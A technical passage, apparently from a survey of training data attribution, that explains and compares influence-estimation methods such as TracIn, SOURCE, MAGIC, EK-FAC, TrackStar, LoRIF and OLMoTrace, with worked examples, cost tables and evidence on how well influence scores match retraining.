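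TracIn's idealised scores for all the training examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss over training. Influence-function scores add up to zero at a minimum of the training loss, so they only measure each example's influence relative to the others.

Garima and colleagues object to leave-one-out retraining for a different reason. If a review occurs twice in the data, deleting one copy may have almost no effect, even though the two copies together matter a great deal. This is a fair criticism of leave-one-out retraining as a measure of credit, but it is less convincing as a criticism of the method's predictions, since deleting one copy will indeed change almost nothing.

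### Unrolling the training run

TracIn counts an early step at full strength even if later training erased its effect. Unrolling corrects this by following each change through all the later steps. If the weights are off by a small amount before a step, they are off by (1 − ηH) times that amount after it, where H is the Hessian of the batch used in that step and 1 stands for the identity matrix. In the worked example this factor is 0.9, so about 35% of a change is left after 10 steps and less than 0.01% after 100. For batches of B examples, the estimated movement of the final weights when *z* is missing is

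Δ = sum over the steps that used z of (η/B) × (product of the factors 1 − ηH for all later steps) × ∇L(z)

Multiplying this by ∇L(q) gives the change in the query's loss. After 100 steps in the worked example, the results are +0.67, +0.33 and −1.00, the same as the influence function gives. After fewer steps they would differ, because unrolling describes the model at the point where training stopped.

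Exact unrolling needs the weights from every step. According to Bae and colleagues, the largest model to which anyone had applied it by 2024 had only 300,000 weights. Their own method, SOURCE, divides the run into a few segments and assumes that within each one the gradients and the Hessian vary around a fixed average, independently from step to step. The sum over the *K* steps of a segment then reduces to a short formula. Where an influence function multiplies by 1/σ in a direction with curvature σ, SOURCE multiplies by

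(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

With η = 0.1 and K = 100, both this factor and 1/σ are practically 1 when σ = 1. When σ = 0.001, the factor is about 10, whereas 1/σ is 1,000. The smaller number is more realistic because 100 short steps cannot move the weights far along a nearly flat direction. Damping has almost the same effect, so the derivation also gives a reason for using it and suggests a value, λ = 1/(ηK).

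SOURCE can also handle training in stages. The effect of an example from an earlier segment is multiplied by e^(−ηKσ) in each later one, so it fades in steep directions and persists in flat ones. Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints. The approximation is less accurate if the gradients change a lot within a segment, and using more segments requires more computation.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids these approximations. It treats the loss on the query as a function of how much each training example counts, and computes the exact derivative of that function through the entire training run. It starts from the gradient of the query's loss at the final weights and works backwards. At each step, it records how much every example in the batch contributed, then computes the gradient with respect to the weights before that step. It keeps memory use low by saving and recomputing earlier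 states efficiently.

Even with an exact derivative, the prediction is a straight-line approximation, so for the value 1 in the worked example, MAGIC would also predict +0.67, not +1.50. Ilyas and Engstrom find that its accuracy declines as they remove more data. The method also requires smooth training, meaning that small changes in how much an example counts produce only small changes in the derivative. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom sometimes work around this by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but this leaves out the influence of the data used in those steps.

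MAGIC addresses a slightly different question from the one Bae and colleagues pose. It predicts how a particular model would have turned out if it had been trained on different data, with the same starting weights and the same order of examples. Averaging the predictions over several random seeds gives the effect of the change in data on a typical training run.

One MAGIC calculation covers all the training examples for a single query. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that it also predicts the effect of removing any subset of them. But each new query requires another calculation, which takes as much compute as three to five training runs. For 10,000 training sentences, leave-one-out retraining would therefore start to take less compute than MAGIC at between 2,000 and 3,300 queries.

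### Representer points

Representer points, which Yeh, Kim and colleagues proposed in 2018, explain the number that a model computes for a label before it converts that number into a probability. As Garima and colleagues describe it, the method keeps every layer except the last fixed. It then retrains the last layer with a penalty of λ times the squared length of its weights *w*. At the minimum, the gradient of the average loss and the gradient of the penalty cancel out. This is only possible if *w* is a weighted sum of the training examples' hidden representations h(z) from the layer below. The output for the query, w·h(q), therefore splits into one term per training example:

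output(q) = sum over z of α(z) × h(z)·h(q)

α(z) = −(1/(2λn)) × (derivative of the loss on z with respect to the model's output for z)

(Garima and colleagues print the derivative for the query, but the condition for the minimum requires the derivative for the training example.) A training sentence has a large influence if its hidden representation has a large dot product with the query's and the model still predicts it poorly.

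The split is exact for the retrained layer, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing *z*, because retraining without *z* would also change α for all the other examples. The method ignores whatever an example contributed through the lower layers. Retraining the last layer can also produce a model that behaves differently from the original, and the explanation then applies to the retrained model rather than the original.

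### Regression on retrained models

Datamodels, which Ilyas, Park and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimate influence from experiments. A researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data, records each model's loss on the query, and fits a linear regression:

predicted loss on q = b + sum of a(z) over all z in the subset

A helpful example lowers the loss, so its coefficient a(z) is negative, and −a(z) estimates the effect of removing it. The method assumes that the effects of different examples are roughly additive, which they were not in the worked example when both the 1 and the 2 were missing. It makes no assumptions about minima or curvature.

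The coefficients also measure something slightly different from leave-one-out retraining, because they average over subsets that lack many other examples as well. This helps with duplicates. If each subset contains a random half of the data, one copy of a review will often appear without the other, which makes its effect measurable.

The drawback is that this method requires many training runs. With 10,000 sentences, an ordinary regression needs at least 10,001 models, more than leave-one-out retraining does. Assuming that most coefficients are zero reduces this number, but Bae and colleagues still think that methods based on repeated retraining are often impractical for modern networks.

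TRAK, from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), approximates such a regression with gradients. It treats the network's output as a linear function of the weights near their trained values, so it can solve the regression without retraining on thousands of subsets. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, TRAK computes a gradient for every training example and every query on each of *k* models, multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to make it much shorter, and stores the result. Five models, 10,000 training sentences and 872 queries would require 54,360 gradients. The results depend on how well the linear approximation holds and how much information the shortened gradients retain.

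### Similarity of hidden representations

The cheapest approach ranks training examples by how closely their hidden representations match the query's. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compute it as

similarity(z, q) = h(z)·h(q)

where *h* is either the last token's vector in the final layer or the average of that layer's vectors over all tokens. A program can compute these vectors once, store them and search them quickly for any query. Sun and colleagues describe a version that retrieves the *k* nearest training examples and reports how many of them have the label that the model predicted.

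Like clustering, these methods use hidden representations and do not estimate what retraining would change. Bae and colleagues add that they cannot identify an example as harmful. The same is true of BM25, a search formula that compares texts by their shared words. In the worked example, any measure of similarity would rank the training value 2 first, although removing the 1 does more damage.

What similarity leaves out becomes clear in a classifier with two labels, coded 0 and 1. If *p* is the predicted probability of label 1 and *y* is the correct label, the gradient of the loss for the last layer's weights is (p − y) × h. The product of two such gradients, which TracIn adds up when it uses only this layer, is

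∇L(q)·∇L(z) = (p(q) − y(q)) × (p(z) − y(z)) × h(q)·h(z)

Similarity keeps only the last factor, so it leaves out how wrong the model is on either example and whether their labels agree. Two reviews with nearly the same hidden representation but opposite labels would be each other's closest matches, although their gradients would correctly show that training on one raises the loss on the other.

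## How influence is computed for models with billions of parameters

A gradient has one number per weight, so in a language model with 8 billion weights, the gradient of a single training text takes up 16 GB at two bytes per number. The influence formula multiplies the query's gradient by the inverse Hessian and then by the gradient of each training text. It therefore requires three kinds of work: inverting the Hessian, computing a gradient for every training text, and storing and searching those gradients so that later queries can reuse them. Most methods reduce one kind of work far more than the other two.

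### Inverting the Hessian

The Hessian of this model would have 8 billion rows and 8 billion columns, so nobody computes it in full. The formula only requires the product of H⁻¹ with a vector. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that it is more efficient to multiply the query's gradient by H⁻¹ first and then take the dot product of the result with each training gradient. Each query then requires only one product with H⁻¹, however many training texts there are.

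Koh and Liang computed this product with an iterative solver, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by H without ever storing H. The conjugate gradient method, a standard solver for large systems of equations, uses the whole training set at every step. They found it more practical to use LiSSA, which works with small batches. To multiply a vector *v* by the inverse, LiSSA starts with r = v and repeats

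new r = v + r − α(H + λ)r

where λ is the damping and α keeps the steps small. Once *r* stops changing, αr is the answer. With a single weight, v = 1, a curvature (including damping) of 2 and α = 0.25, *r* goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and approaches 2, so αr approaches ½, which is indeed 1 divided by the curvature.

With a curvature of 0.02 and the same α, LiSSA would need about 600 steps to get within 5% of the answer. A large network has both steep and nearly flat directions, and α has to be small enough for the steepest, so accurate results often take thousands of steps. Each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and the whole process has to be repeated for every new query. If α is too large, *r* grows without limit. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Sample Based Explanation Methods for NLP*, had this problem with only 12 million weights from RoBERTa. They stabilised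 the solver by capping large gradients, shrinking the running total at each step and stopping early, all of which can change the answer.

Grosse and colleagues instead used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which fits a simplified Hessian once and can then invert it with little compute for any number of queries. EK-FAC approximates the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as linear in the weights and, unlike the full Hessian, never has negative curvature.

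Consider a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, whose weight matrix has a million entries. For one token, the gradient for the weight that connects input *j* to output *i* is a product of two numbers:

gradient for weight (i, j) = s(i) × a(j)

where a(j) is the value of the input and s(i) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The layer's block of the Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, which makes 10¹² entries, and each is an average over many tokens:

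entry for weights (i, j) and (k, l) = average of s(i) × s(k) × a(j) × a(l)

(To get the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the program computes *s* as if the correct next token were one drawn at random from the model's own predictions.)

K-FAC, the simpler method on which EK-FAC builds, assumes that the inputs and the output derivatives are independent. The average of the product then splits into a product of averages:

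entry ≈ (average of s(i) × s(k)) × (average of a(j) × a(l))

The averages on the left form a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix S, and those on the right form another matrix A. These two Kronecker factors together hold 2 million numbers instead of 10¹² and are easy to invert. If V is a gradient for this layer, written as a matrix, its product with the inverse Hessian is S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

EK-FAC then computes the eigenvectors of A, along which the inputs are uncorrelated, and those of S, along which the output derivatives are uncorrelated. Pairing each eigenvector of A with each eigenvector of S gives a million directions for the weights. EK-FAC keeps these directions but replaces the curvature K-FAC assigns to each with the average squared gradient measured along it. To apply the inverse, it rotates V into these directions, divides each number by the corresponding curvature plus λ, and rotates the result back.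 The eigenvectors and curvatures take up three times as much memory as the layer's weights, or 5.25 times as much for a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs.

The independence assumptions can make the curvature estimate wrong. Suppose a layer has one input and one output, and *a* and *s* are both 2 for half of the tokens and both 0 for the rest. The true curvature is the average of a² × s², which is 8, but K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of s² and gets 2 × 2 = 4. EK-FAC's correction restores the 8. In a full-sized layer, however, it corrects only the curvature along each direction, and the directions still come from K-FAC's assumption.

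Both methods also set the curvature between different layers to zero. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and both weights are 1. Raising one weight slightly and lowering the other by the same amount barely changes the output, so the loss is flat in that direction. The loss is steep when both weights rise together. Treating the layers separately makes the two directions look equally steep, which doubles every influence score. A constant factor would not affect the ranking, but in a real network the error varies by direction. The assumption is convenient because it makes the influence score a sum with one term per layer.

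In a transformer, the gradient for a text is a sum over its tokens, which complicates the method. Grosse and colleagues fit A and S as if the tokens were independent, but compute the corrected curvatures from the true sums. They compute influence only through the multilayer perceptrons, which process each token's vector separately and contain most of the transformer's weights. They leave out influence through the attention layers, which pass information between tokens.

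In comparisons on models with up to 810 million weights, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster when there were several queries. Grosse and colleagues then applied it to a model with 52 billion weights. EK-FAC's correction may matter less than its factorisation. Sindlinger and colleagues found that the correction did not clearly improve their results, and they used plain K-FAC because the correction requires another pass over the training data. This finding may not apply to a model with 52 billion weights, since they used compressed gradients and models no larger than GPT-2 Medium.

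### Computing fewer or smaller gradients

With EK-FAC, computing the training gradients becomes the most compute-intensive step. Doing this for a whole training corpus costs about as much as training the model, which Grosse and colleagues put at millions of dollars. Full gradients are too large to store, so a new query would require computing them again.

One way to reduce computation is to score only the most promising training examples. FastIF, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2021, chooses them with a nearest-neighbour search. Grosse and colleagues tried a variant of BM25, which selected the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive tokens with the query. Both filters assume that influential texts resemble the query, which was not true even in the earlier worked example. Filtering also makes results hard to compare across queries, because differences in their influential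 texts may come from the filter.

Grosse and colleagues therefore also scanned unfiltered data, processing many queries in the same pass. A training gradient doesn't depend on the query, so a program can compute it once, compare it with hundreds of queries and discard it. The query gradients, already multiplied by H⁻¹, have to stay in memory during the scan. Grosse and colleagues compress them by approximating each matrix as a product of two thin ones with 32 columns each. This shrinks a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix from a million numbers to 64,000 and hardly changes the scores.

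The researchers scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens, which was only a fraction of the training corpus. They estimated from the distribution of scores that, for most queries, 5 million random sequences would contain ten with scores at least as high as the filter's top ten. The scan was therefore competitive with the filter, but it probably still missed some of the most influential texts.

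Another way to reduce computation is to compute gradients for only some of the weights, usually those of the last layer. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is the wrong layer because nearly every training example uses its weights. Many examples push those weights strongly in opposite directions, so their updates cancel out. Each example then gets a large influence score even though the weights hardly changed. The paper measures this cancellation by dividing the total size of all the examples' updates by the distance the weights moved.

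For a small news classifier, this ratio was 1,863 in the first layer and 2,966 in the last. It was highest, at 16,789, for the network's 102 bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds to its outputs regardless of the input. These terms contributed more to the total pull than the other 21,120 weights outside the word embeddings combined.

The first layer of a text classifier is its table of word embeddings, the initial vector for each token. Yeh and colleagues apply TracIn to this table. It has 23 million entries in BERT, but a sentence has non-zero gradients only for the words it contains, so the score reduces to a sum over shared words:

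score(z, q) = sum over words w in both texts of (gradient of L(z) for w)·(gradient of L(q) for w)

The score is a sum over shared words, but each word's contribution depends on context because the gradient reaches the embeddings through all the higher layers. In one illustration, "not" contributed 0.34 to the score between "I do not like him" and "I do not like to read", but −0.05 when the other sentence used "not only". The contributions also show which words matter to the score. In a comparison of two comments about laziness, "lazy" accounted for −7.6 of a total of −9.2.

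Yeh and colleagues tested the scores by removing the 10 to 100 training examples scored as most helpful, out of 50,000, then retraining BERT and measuring how far its prediction for the correct label fell. On toxic comments, the average fall was 0.100 for scores computed from word embeddings and 0.013 for scores computed from the last layer. On news topics, it was 0.166 and 0.021. Word overlap may explain part of this advantage, since a score that combined shared words with the model's error on each example reached 0.067 and 0.090. In a separate test with little overlap, the embeddings still did somewhat better (0.018 against 0.006), mainly because all texts share start and end tokens. But this test kept the embeddings fixed during training, and when they could change, no method picked examples whose removal had an effect. Yeh and colleagues limit their claim to classifiers, and it may not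 hold for models that generate text.

For models fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), influence can be computed from a different small set of weights. LoRA leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and adds to each the product of two thin matrices, called an adapter. For a 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix, two thin matrices with eight columns each have 16,000 numbers in total, instead of a million. LESS, a 2024 method by Xia and colleagues, compares the adapter gradients of training texts and queries by cosine similarity. DataInf, by Kwon and colleagues, adds a closed formula for the inverse Hessian.

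These methods save more storage than time, because they still have to run every text forwards and backwards through the whole network. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) timed both in *Influcoder*, and each took about 80 minutes on 10,000 texts with a model of 1 billion weights. Adapter gradients also cannot capture how the original weights learned before fine-tuning.

### Scoring parts of a text

A long training text may influence a prediction through one phrase. Zhang, Huang and colleagues score such a phrase by masking it and measuring how the gradient changes:

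score(span, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀH⁻¹(∇L(z) − ∇L(z with the span masked))

This is Koh and Liang's formula for editing a training example, with the masked text as the edited version. Zhang and colleagues can also mask a span in the query, to find which phrase in a training review affected how the model treated a particular phrase in a new review.

To avoid the Hessian, they replace the formula with a sum of gradient products, as TracIn does. They object to TracIn's use of older checkpoints because these can differ greatly from the final model, whose prediction needs explaining. So they make three copies of the final model, train each for one small step on a different random batch, and sum the gradient products across the copies. This requires six gradients for a training text with one candidate span and 33 for a text with ten.

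This takes less compute than the iterative solver, but the copies probably add little. After one small step they are nearly the same model, so the sum should be close to three times the plain gradient product from the final model. The scores therefore still describe the final model, but they leave out the curvature, and Koh and Liang's scores sometimes had the wrong sign without it.

Grosse and colleagues score individual tokens without computing extra gradients, because a text's gradient is already a sum over its tokens. These scores are harder to interpret than those from masking. Each token's score also reflects the tokens around it, and the highest score often falls on the word before the one that matters, because the model predicts each word at the position before it.

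### Shortening gradients so that they can be stored

To answer new queries without recomputing the training gradients, a program has to store them in a much shorter form. TRAK shortens them by random projection, multiplying every gradient by the same random matrix, which approximately preserves their dot products. If each shortened gradient has 4,096 numbers, at two bytes per number, the gradients for ten million documents take up about 82 GB. The full gradients of the model with 8 billion weights would take up 160 million GB.

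Projecting gradients to fewer numbers makes the scores noisier. Two gradients of length 1 at right angles have a dot product of 0, but after projection to 4,096 numbers it is typically off by about 0.016. Among ten million unrelated documents, the highest chance score would be around 0.08, so a relevant document with a true similarity of 0.05 could rank below unrelated ones. With 65,536 numbers, the highest chance score falls to about 0.02.

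The random matrix can become too large. Projecting the gradient of one 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix to 4,096 numbers would take about 4 billion random numbers. A two-sided projection multiplies the gradient by a random 64-by-1,000 matrix on the left and a random 1,000-by-64 matrix on the right. The result is a 64-by-64 matrix, which also has 4,096 entries, but the projection needs only 128,000 random numbers.

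Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, built this projection into TrackStar, which processes each text in five steps:

1. Compute the gradient for all weights except the token embeddings. For a query, only the tokens of the answer count towards the loss.
2. Divide each coordinate by its typical size. The optimiser already estimates these sizes during training. Without this correction, a few unusually large coordinates could dominate every dot product, as they can in clustering.
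3. Project the gradient. For the model with 8 billion weights, Chang and colleagues form 16 groups of layers and reduce each to a 64-by-64 matrix, which gives 65,536 numbers in total.
4. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R is a matrix of average products between coordinates of the shortened gradients and stands in for the Hessian. Doing this to both the query and the training text has the same effect as putting R⁻¹ between them.
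5. Scale the vector to length 1.

The score is the dot product of the two resulting vectors. R mixes averages from the training texts and the queries, which shrinks whatever all the queries have in common. Without this mixing, queries that share wording would mostly retrieve texts with similar wording.

Because TrackStar scales gradients to length 1, it compares only their directions and ignores the fact that a training text with a larger gradient moves the weights further. Its scores therefore can't estimate how much the loss would rise without a given text. Yet the scaling made the ranking much better in Chang and colleagues' own test, which trains the model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measures how much the probability of the correct answer rises. The average rise was only 0.04 percentage points without steps 4 and 5, 1.95 with the scaling (step 5) alone, and 2.11 with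 both. Unscaled scores had often favoured long, irrelevant passages, which have large gradients.

Such problems may not show up in small tests. *TRAK* (2023) includes a fact-tracing experiment, which looks for the training texts that express a fact the model has learned. When Chang and colleagues repeated it with 300 extra candidates per query, TRAK scored 0.401, where 1 would mean that a supporting sentence always ranked first. With 19.6 million candidates, it scored 0.001. They attribute the failure largely to the missing scaling and to a correction that TRAK applies to each whole text instead of each token.

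Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to search all 365 million passages in their model's training data, about 160 billion tokens. The stored gradients took up 87 TB. Results for the largest model were still improving when the gradient vectors reached 65,536 numbers, but the team did not have enough memory for longer ones.

### Compressing further

Li, Le and colleagues (2026) show in *LoRIF* that reading stored gradients can take longer than comparing them. They timed LoGRA, which uses the same two-sided projection, on 1,000 queries and 233,000 training texts. The run took 211 seconds, 96% of which was spent loading gradients.

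LoRIF stores an approximation to each shortened gradient matrix, usually the product of one column and one row. For a 64-by-64 matrix, that means 128 numbers instead of 4,096, so the 82 GB in the earlier example would shrink to about 2.6 GB. The approximation loses detail, but the saved space allows a larger projection. A 256-by-256 matrix stored this way takes 512 numbers, an eighth of what the full 64-by-64 matrix takes. Li and colleagues found that a larger projection improved the scores more than a closer approximation did.

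LoRIF also simplifies the curvature matrix, which can exceed 80 GB for one layer of a small GPT-2. It keeps only the directions in which the training gradients vary most and treats all others as having no curvature beyond the damping. Together, the two changes cut the 211 seconds to 7. At comparable score quality, LoRIF used 2.3 to 20 times less storage than LoGRA and answered queries 1.3 to 20 times faster. The largest test used a model with 70 billion weights but only 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, about 1% as many texts as in TrackStar's search.

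Influcoder avoids computing gradients for most texts. Kachler and colleagues compute adapter gradients for a sample of training texts and queries, then train a small encoder, which turns each text into one vector. They train it so that the similarities between its vectors match those between the gradients. Scoring a new text then takes a single pass through the encoder. The encoder has 68 million weights and was 35 times faster than running LoGRA on a target model with 4 billion weights, and 18 times faster than running LoGRA on a smaller substitute model. It can store as few as 512 numbers per text.

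Influcoder is somewhat less accurate than LESS. In a test of finding 66 toxic examples among 10,000 texts, LESS scored 0.659 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, Influcoder scored 0.646, and the same encoder without the special training scored 0.544. On a second set of texts, LESS scored 0.758 and Influcoder 0.714. The first search, including setup, took about 6 minutes with Influcoder and 80 with LESS. But Kachler and colleagues report that performance drops significantly on kinds of text that the encoder didn't see in training. Influcoder also learns from gradient similarities that leave out the Hessian, so it will reproduce any errors in those similarities.

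### Matching text instead of estimating influence

Searching for matching text takes much less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches trillions of training tokens for text that matches a model's output. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. To find a phrase, the program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. Searching a trillion positions this way takes only about 40 steps.

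*Understanding AI from the Inside* illustrates the procedure with a model's short biography of Celine Dion. For each token that starts a word, OLMoTrace finds the longest sequence beginning there that also appears verbatim in the training corpus, then drops matches that lie inside longer ones. One remaining match is "Her career took off when she won the 1988". BM25 then ranks the documents that contain the matches.

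OLMoTrace doesn't estimate influence, because its calculation uses no gradients or weights. A match shows that the model could have learned a phrase from a document, but if thousands of other documents contain the same phrase, removing that one would change almost nothing. Because OLMoTrace looks for exact matches, it also misses documents that state the same fact in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on pieces of code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace ranked the true source well for pieces of 7 tokens, but for pieces longer than 15 tokens it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method, because every new name broke up the match.

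The table compares the costs of these methods. For LESS and Influcoder, the sizes come from Kachler and colleagues' tests.

| Method | Passes over the training data | What it stores | Largest model and corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA | One over the candidates per group of queries, plus up to thousands of solver steps per query | Almost nothing | 810 million weights; 500 sequences |
| EK-FAC with shared scans | Two over a sample to fit the Hessian, then one over the candidates per group of queries | About three times the weights of a square layer; no training gradients | 52 billion weights; over 10 million sequences |
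| TracIn on word embeddings | One per checkpoint | Gradients for up to 10 words per text | 110 million weights; 433,000 sentence pairs |
| Span scoring without a Hessian | Six gradients per text with one span | Three copies of the model | RoBERTa-large (12 million of its weights); 11,186 examples |
| LESS | One per checkpoint | Shortened adapter gradients | 4 billion weights with 800 texts; 1 billion with 10,000 |
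| TrackStar | One, plus one over the stored gradients | 87 TB | 8 billion weights; 365 million passages |
| LoRIF | One, plus repeated reading of the stored gradients | Up to 20 times less than LoGRA | 70 billion weights; 3.8 million examples |
| Influcoder | Gradients for a sample, then one pass with the small encoder | From 512 numbers per text | 4 billion weights with 800 texts; 1 billion with 10,000 |
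| OLMoTrace | One to build the index; no gradients | A sorted list of all positions in the corpus | Trillions of tokens; works without the model's weights |

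## Whether influence scores match retraining and one another

An influence score is a prediction about the effect of retraining, so retraining is an obvious but imperfect way to check it. The scores may estimate something slightly different from that effect, and retraining itself gives unstable results.

### Three tests

The most direct test is to retrain the model without each of a few dozen training examples in turn (leave-one-out retraining) and correlate the measured changes in the query's loss with the influence scores. Most papers report Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of two lists. It is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A method can therefore have a correlation of 1 even if every change it predicts is far too small.

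Another test is to remove many top-ranked examples together and compare the result with random removal. Han and colleagues did this for sentiment, and Yeh and colleagues did it for toxic comments and news. Removing a group has a larger effect than removing one example, so this test needs few training runs. But it checks only the top of the ranking, and it doesn't show whether the examples within the group are ranked correctly.

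The linear datamodeling score, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues introduced with TRAK, evaluates the whole ranking of training examples. The researcher draws many random, equal-sized subsets of the training data, trains a model on each and records its loss on a query. The researcher then predicts each loss by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in that subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, averaged over queries.

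The earlier example, with training values 1, 2 and 6 and the query 2, has only three subsets of two values, so it can be worked out by hand. The influence estimate for each subset is the loss on all the data, 0.5, plus the predicted change from removing the missing value. For comparison, the last column scores each subset by the total distance of its values from the query, as a similarity method might, so a larger distance predicts a larger loss.

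| Training subset | Actual loss | Loss predicted by influence function | Total distance from query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.125 | −0.50 | 1 |
| 1 and 6 | 1.125 | 0.83 | 5 |
| 2 and 6 | 2.000 | 1.17 | 4 |

The predicted losses are inaccurate, and one is negative, which is impossible for a squared error. But they are in the right order, so the influence function has a linear datamodeling score of 1. Using distance instead puts the last two subsets in the wrong order and gives a score of 0.5.

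The result reverses when each subset has only one value. The actual losses after training on 1, 2 or 6 alone are 0.5, 0 and 8. The influence function predicts −0.17, 0.17 and 1.5, which puts the first two in the wrong order and gives a score of 0.5, while distance ranks all three correctly. A linear datamodeling score therefore means little without the subset size, because methods that assume small changes have an advantage when each subset keeps most of the data.

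### The evidence that influence functions are fragile

Koh and Liang found that influence scores matched retraining well for a small image network of about 2,600 weights. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether this held more widely. They began with Iris, a dataset of measurements from 150 flowers, and a network small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. They chose the test flower with the highest loss and compared influence scores with retraining for the top sixth of the training flowers.

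The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Weight decay is a common training option that penalizes the squared size of the weights and makes the loss more bowl-shaped. Widening the network's single hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Basu and colleagues attribute the effect of depth partly to sharper curvature, which makes a straight-line approximation less accurate.

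They then tested standard image networks. Among networks trained on handwritten digits with weight decay, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 for the small network, 0.51 for LeNet (44,000 weights) and 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50. For a test image of average difficulty, LeNet's correlation was only 0.29. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images they tried.

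The findings on depth and weight decay are less consistent than the title suggests. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, three of the five networks had higher correlations without weight decay. For ResNet-18, the correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.69. Each correlation comes from one test image and 40 training images, so much of the variation may be due to chance. The image networks also differ in much more than their depth.

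Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for every network size. They found no significant effect of width or depth, and noted that the original study reported no statistical tests. They also object to using rank correlation as the measure, because it was about 0.85 in two of their cases even though the predicted and actual changes matched closely in one and differed considerably in the other.

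They also object that both teams, to save time, retrained from the finished model's weights instead of from scratch. When Epifano and colleagues did this with a network for handwritten digits, the test loss fluctuated during retraining, which suggests that the model had left the minimum that the influence function describes. They conclude that flawed tests are no evidence that influence functions are inaccurate. This is fair, but such tests are no evidence of accuracy either. The correlations that Epifano and colleagues measured also fell sharply in larger image networks. The match therefore still seems poor in large networks, though it looks doubtful that depth by itself is the cause.

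None of these experiments used text.

### A different quantity from retraining

Two years before SOURCE, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, proposed that the scores are mostly accurate but answer a different question. They divided the mismatch between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

- **Warm-start gap.** Retraining from random weights can end at a different minimum from retraining that starts at the current weights. An influence function only describes the surroundings of the current weights.
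- **Proximity gap.** Damping, which makes the Hessian invertible, has the same effect as penalising any movement away from the current weights. Ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
- **Non-convergence gap.** If training stopped early, retraining also continues the unfinished training, which changes the model whether or not an example is missing.
- **Linearisation error.** The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
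- **Solver error.** Programs such as LiSSA only approximate the product with the inverse Hessian.

Suppose that, in the worked example, training on 1, 2 and 6 stopped early, when the estimate θ was 2.5. Retraining without the 1 until convergence would move θ to 4, a shift of 1.5. But continuing to train on all three values would also have moved θ, to 3, so a third of the shift comes from the extra training and not from removing the 1.

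Bae and colleagues define a quantity that leaves out such effects, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the weights that minimise

(average mismatch with the current predictions) − (1/n) × L(z) + (λ/2) × (distance from the current weights)²

The first term penalizes changes to the model's predictions on the training data. For the usual losses, it amounts to training the model on its own current predictions instead of the correct labels. The second term pushes the model to fit *z* less well, and the third is the damping. In the example, θ moves from 2.5 to 3.25 when λ = 0.

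To measure the five parts, they trained each network, then repeated the training 20 times with a different random example missing. They did this for simple classifiers, image networks and a small language model. In every neural network, the first three parts were larger than the two approximation errors. For networks trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlations between influence scores and the three possible targets were:

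| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from current weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

If each correlation rests on 20 removals, the individual numbers are rough, but the difference between the first and last columns is far too large to be chance. The language model was a two-layer transformer trained on newspaper text for only ten passes through the data, because it overfitted quickly. For this model, the non-convergence gap was the largest part. That seems relevant to large language models, whose developers also rarely train until the loss stops falling.

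The effects of changing the training settings fit this account. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and weight decay reduced all five parts. More damping made the solver and the straight-line approximation more accurate but widened the proximity gap. Depth had no strong effect, contrary to Basu and colleagues.

Bae and colleagues constructed the PBRF so that only the two approximation errors would separate it from an influence function. A high correlation between the two therefore shows that these errors are small, but not that the PBRF is what a user wants to know. Bae and colleagues argue that it is adequate for purposes such as finding mislabelled examples, which do not depend on exact retraining.

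If they are right, an influence score can still show that the loss on the suspense drama in the earlier example would rise if the current model were pushed to fit a particular training review less well, with its other predictions held as steady as possible. But it doesn't show that the model would have classified the drama differently if it had been trained without that review. Someone who wants to know whether a model could have produced a passage without training on a certain book needs this second kind of claim.

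Grosse and colleagues interpret influence scores for large language models as estimates of the PBRF, including the scores for their model with 52 billion weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents the PBRF as a response to the original formula's poor performance in practice.

### Retraining as a noisy target

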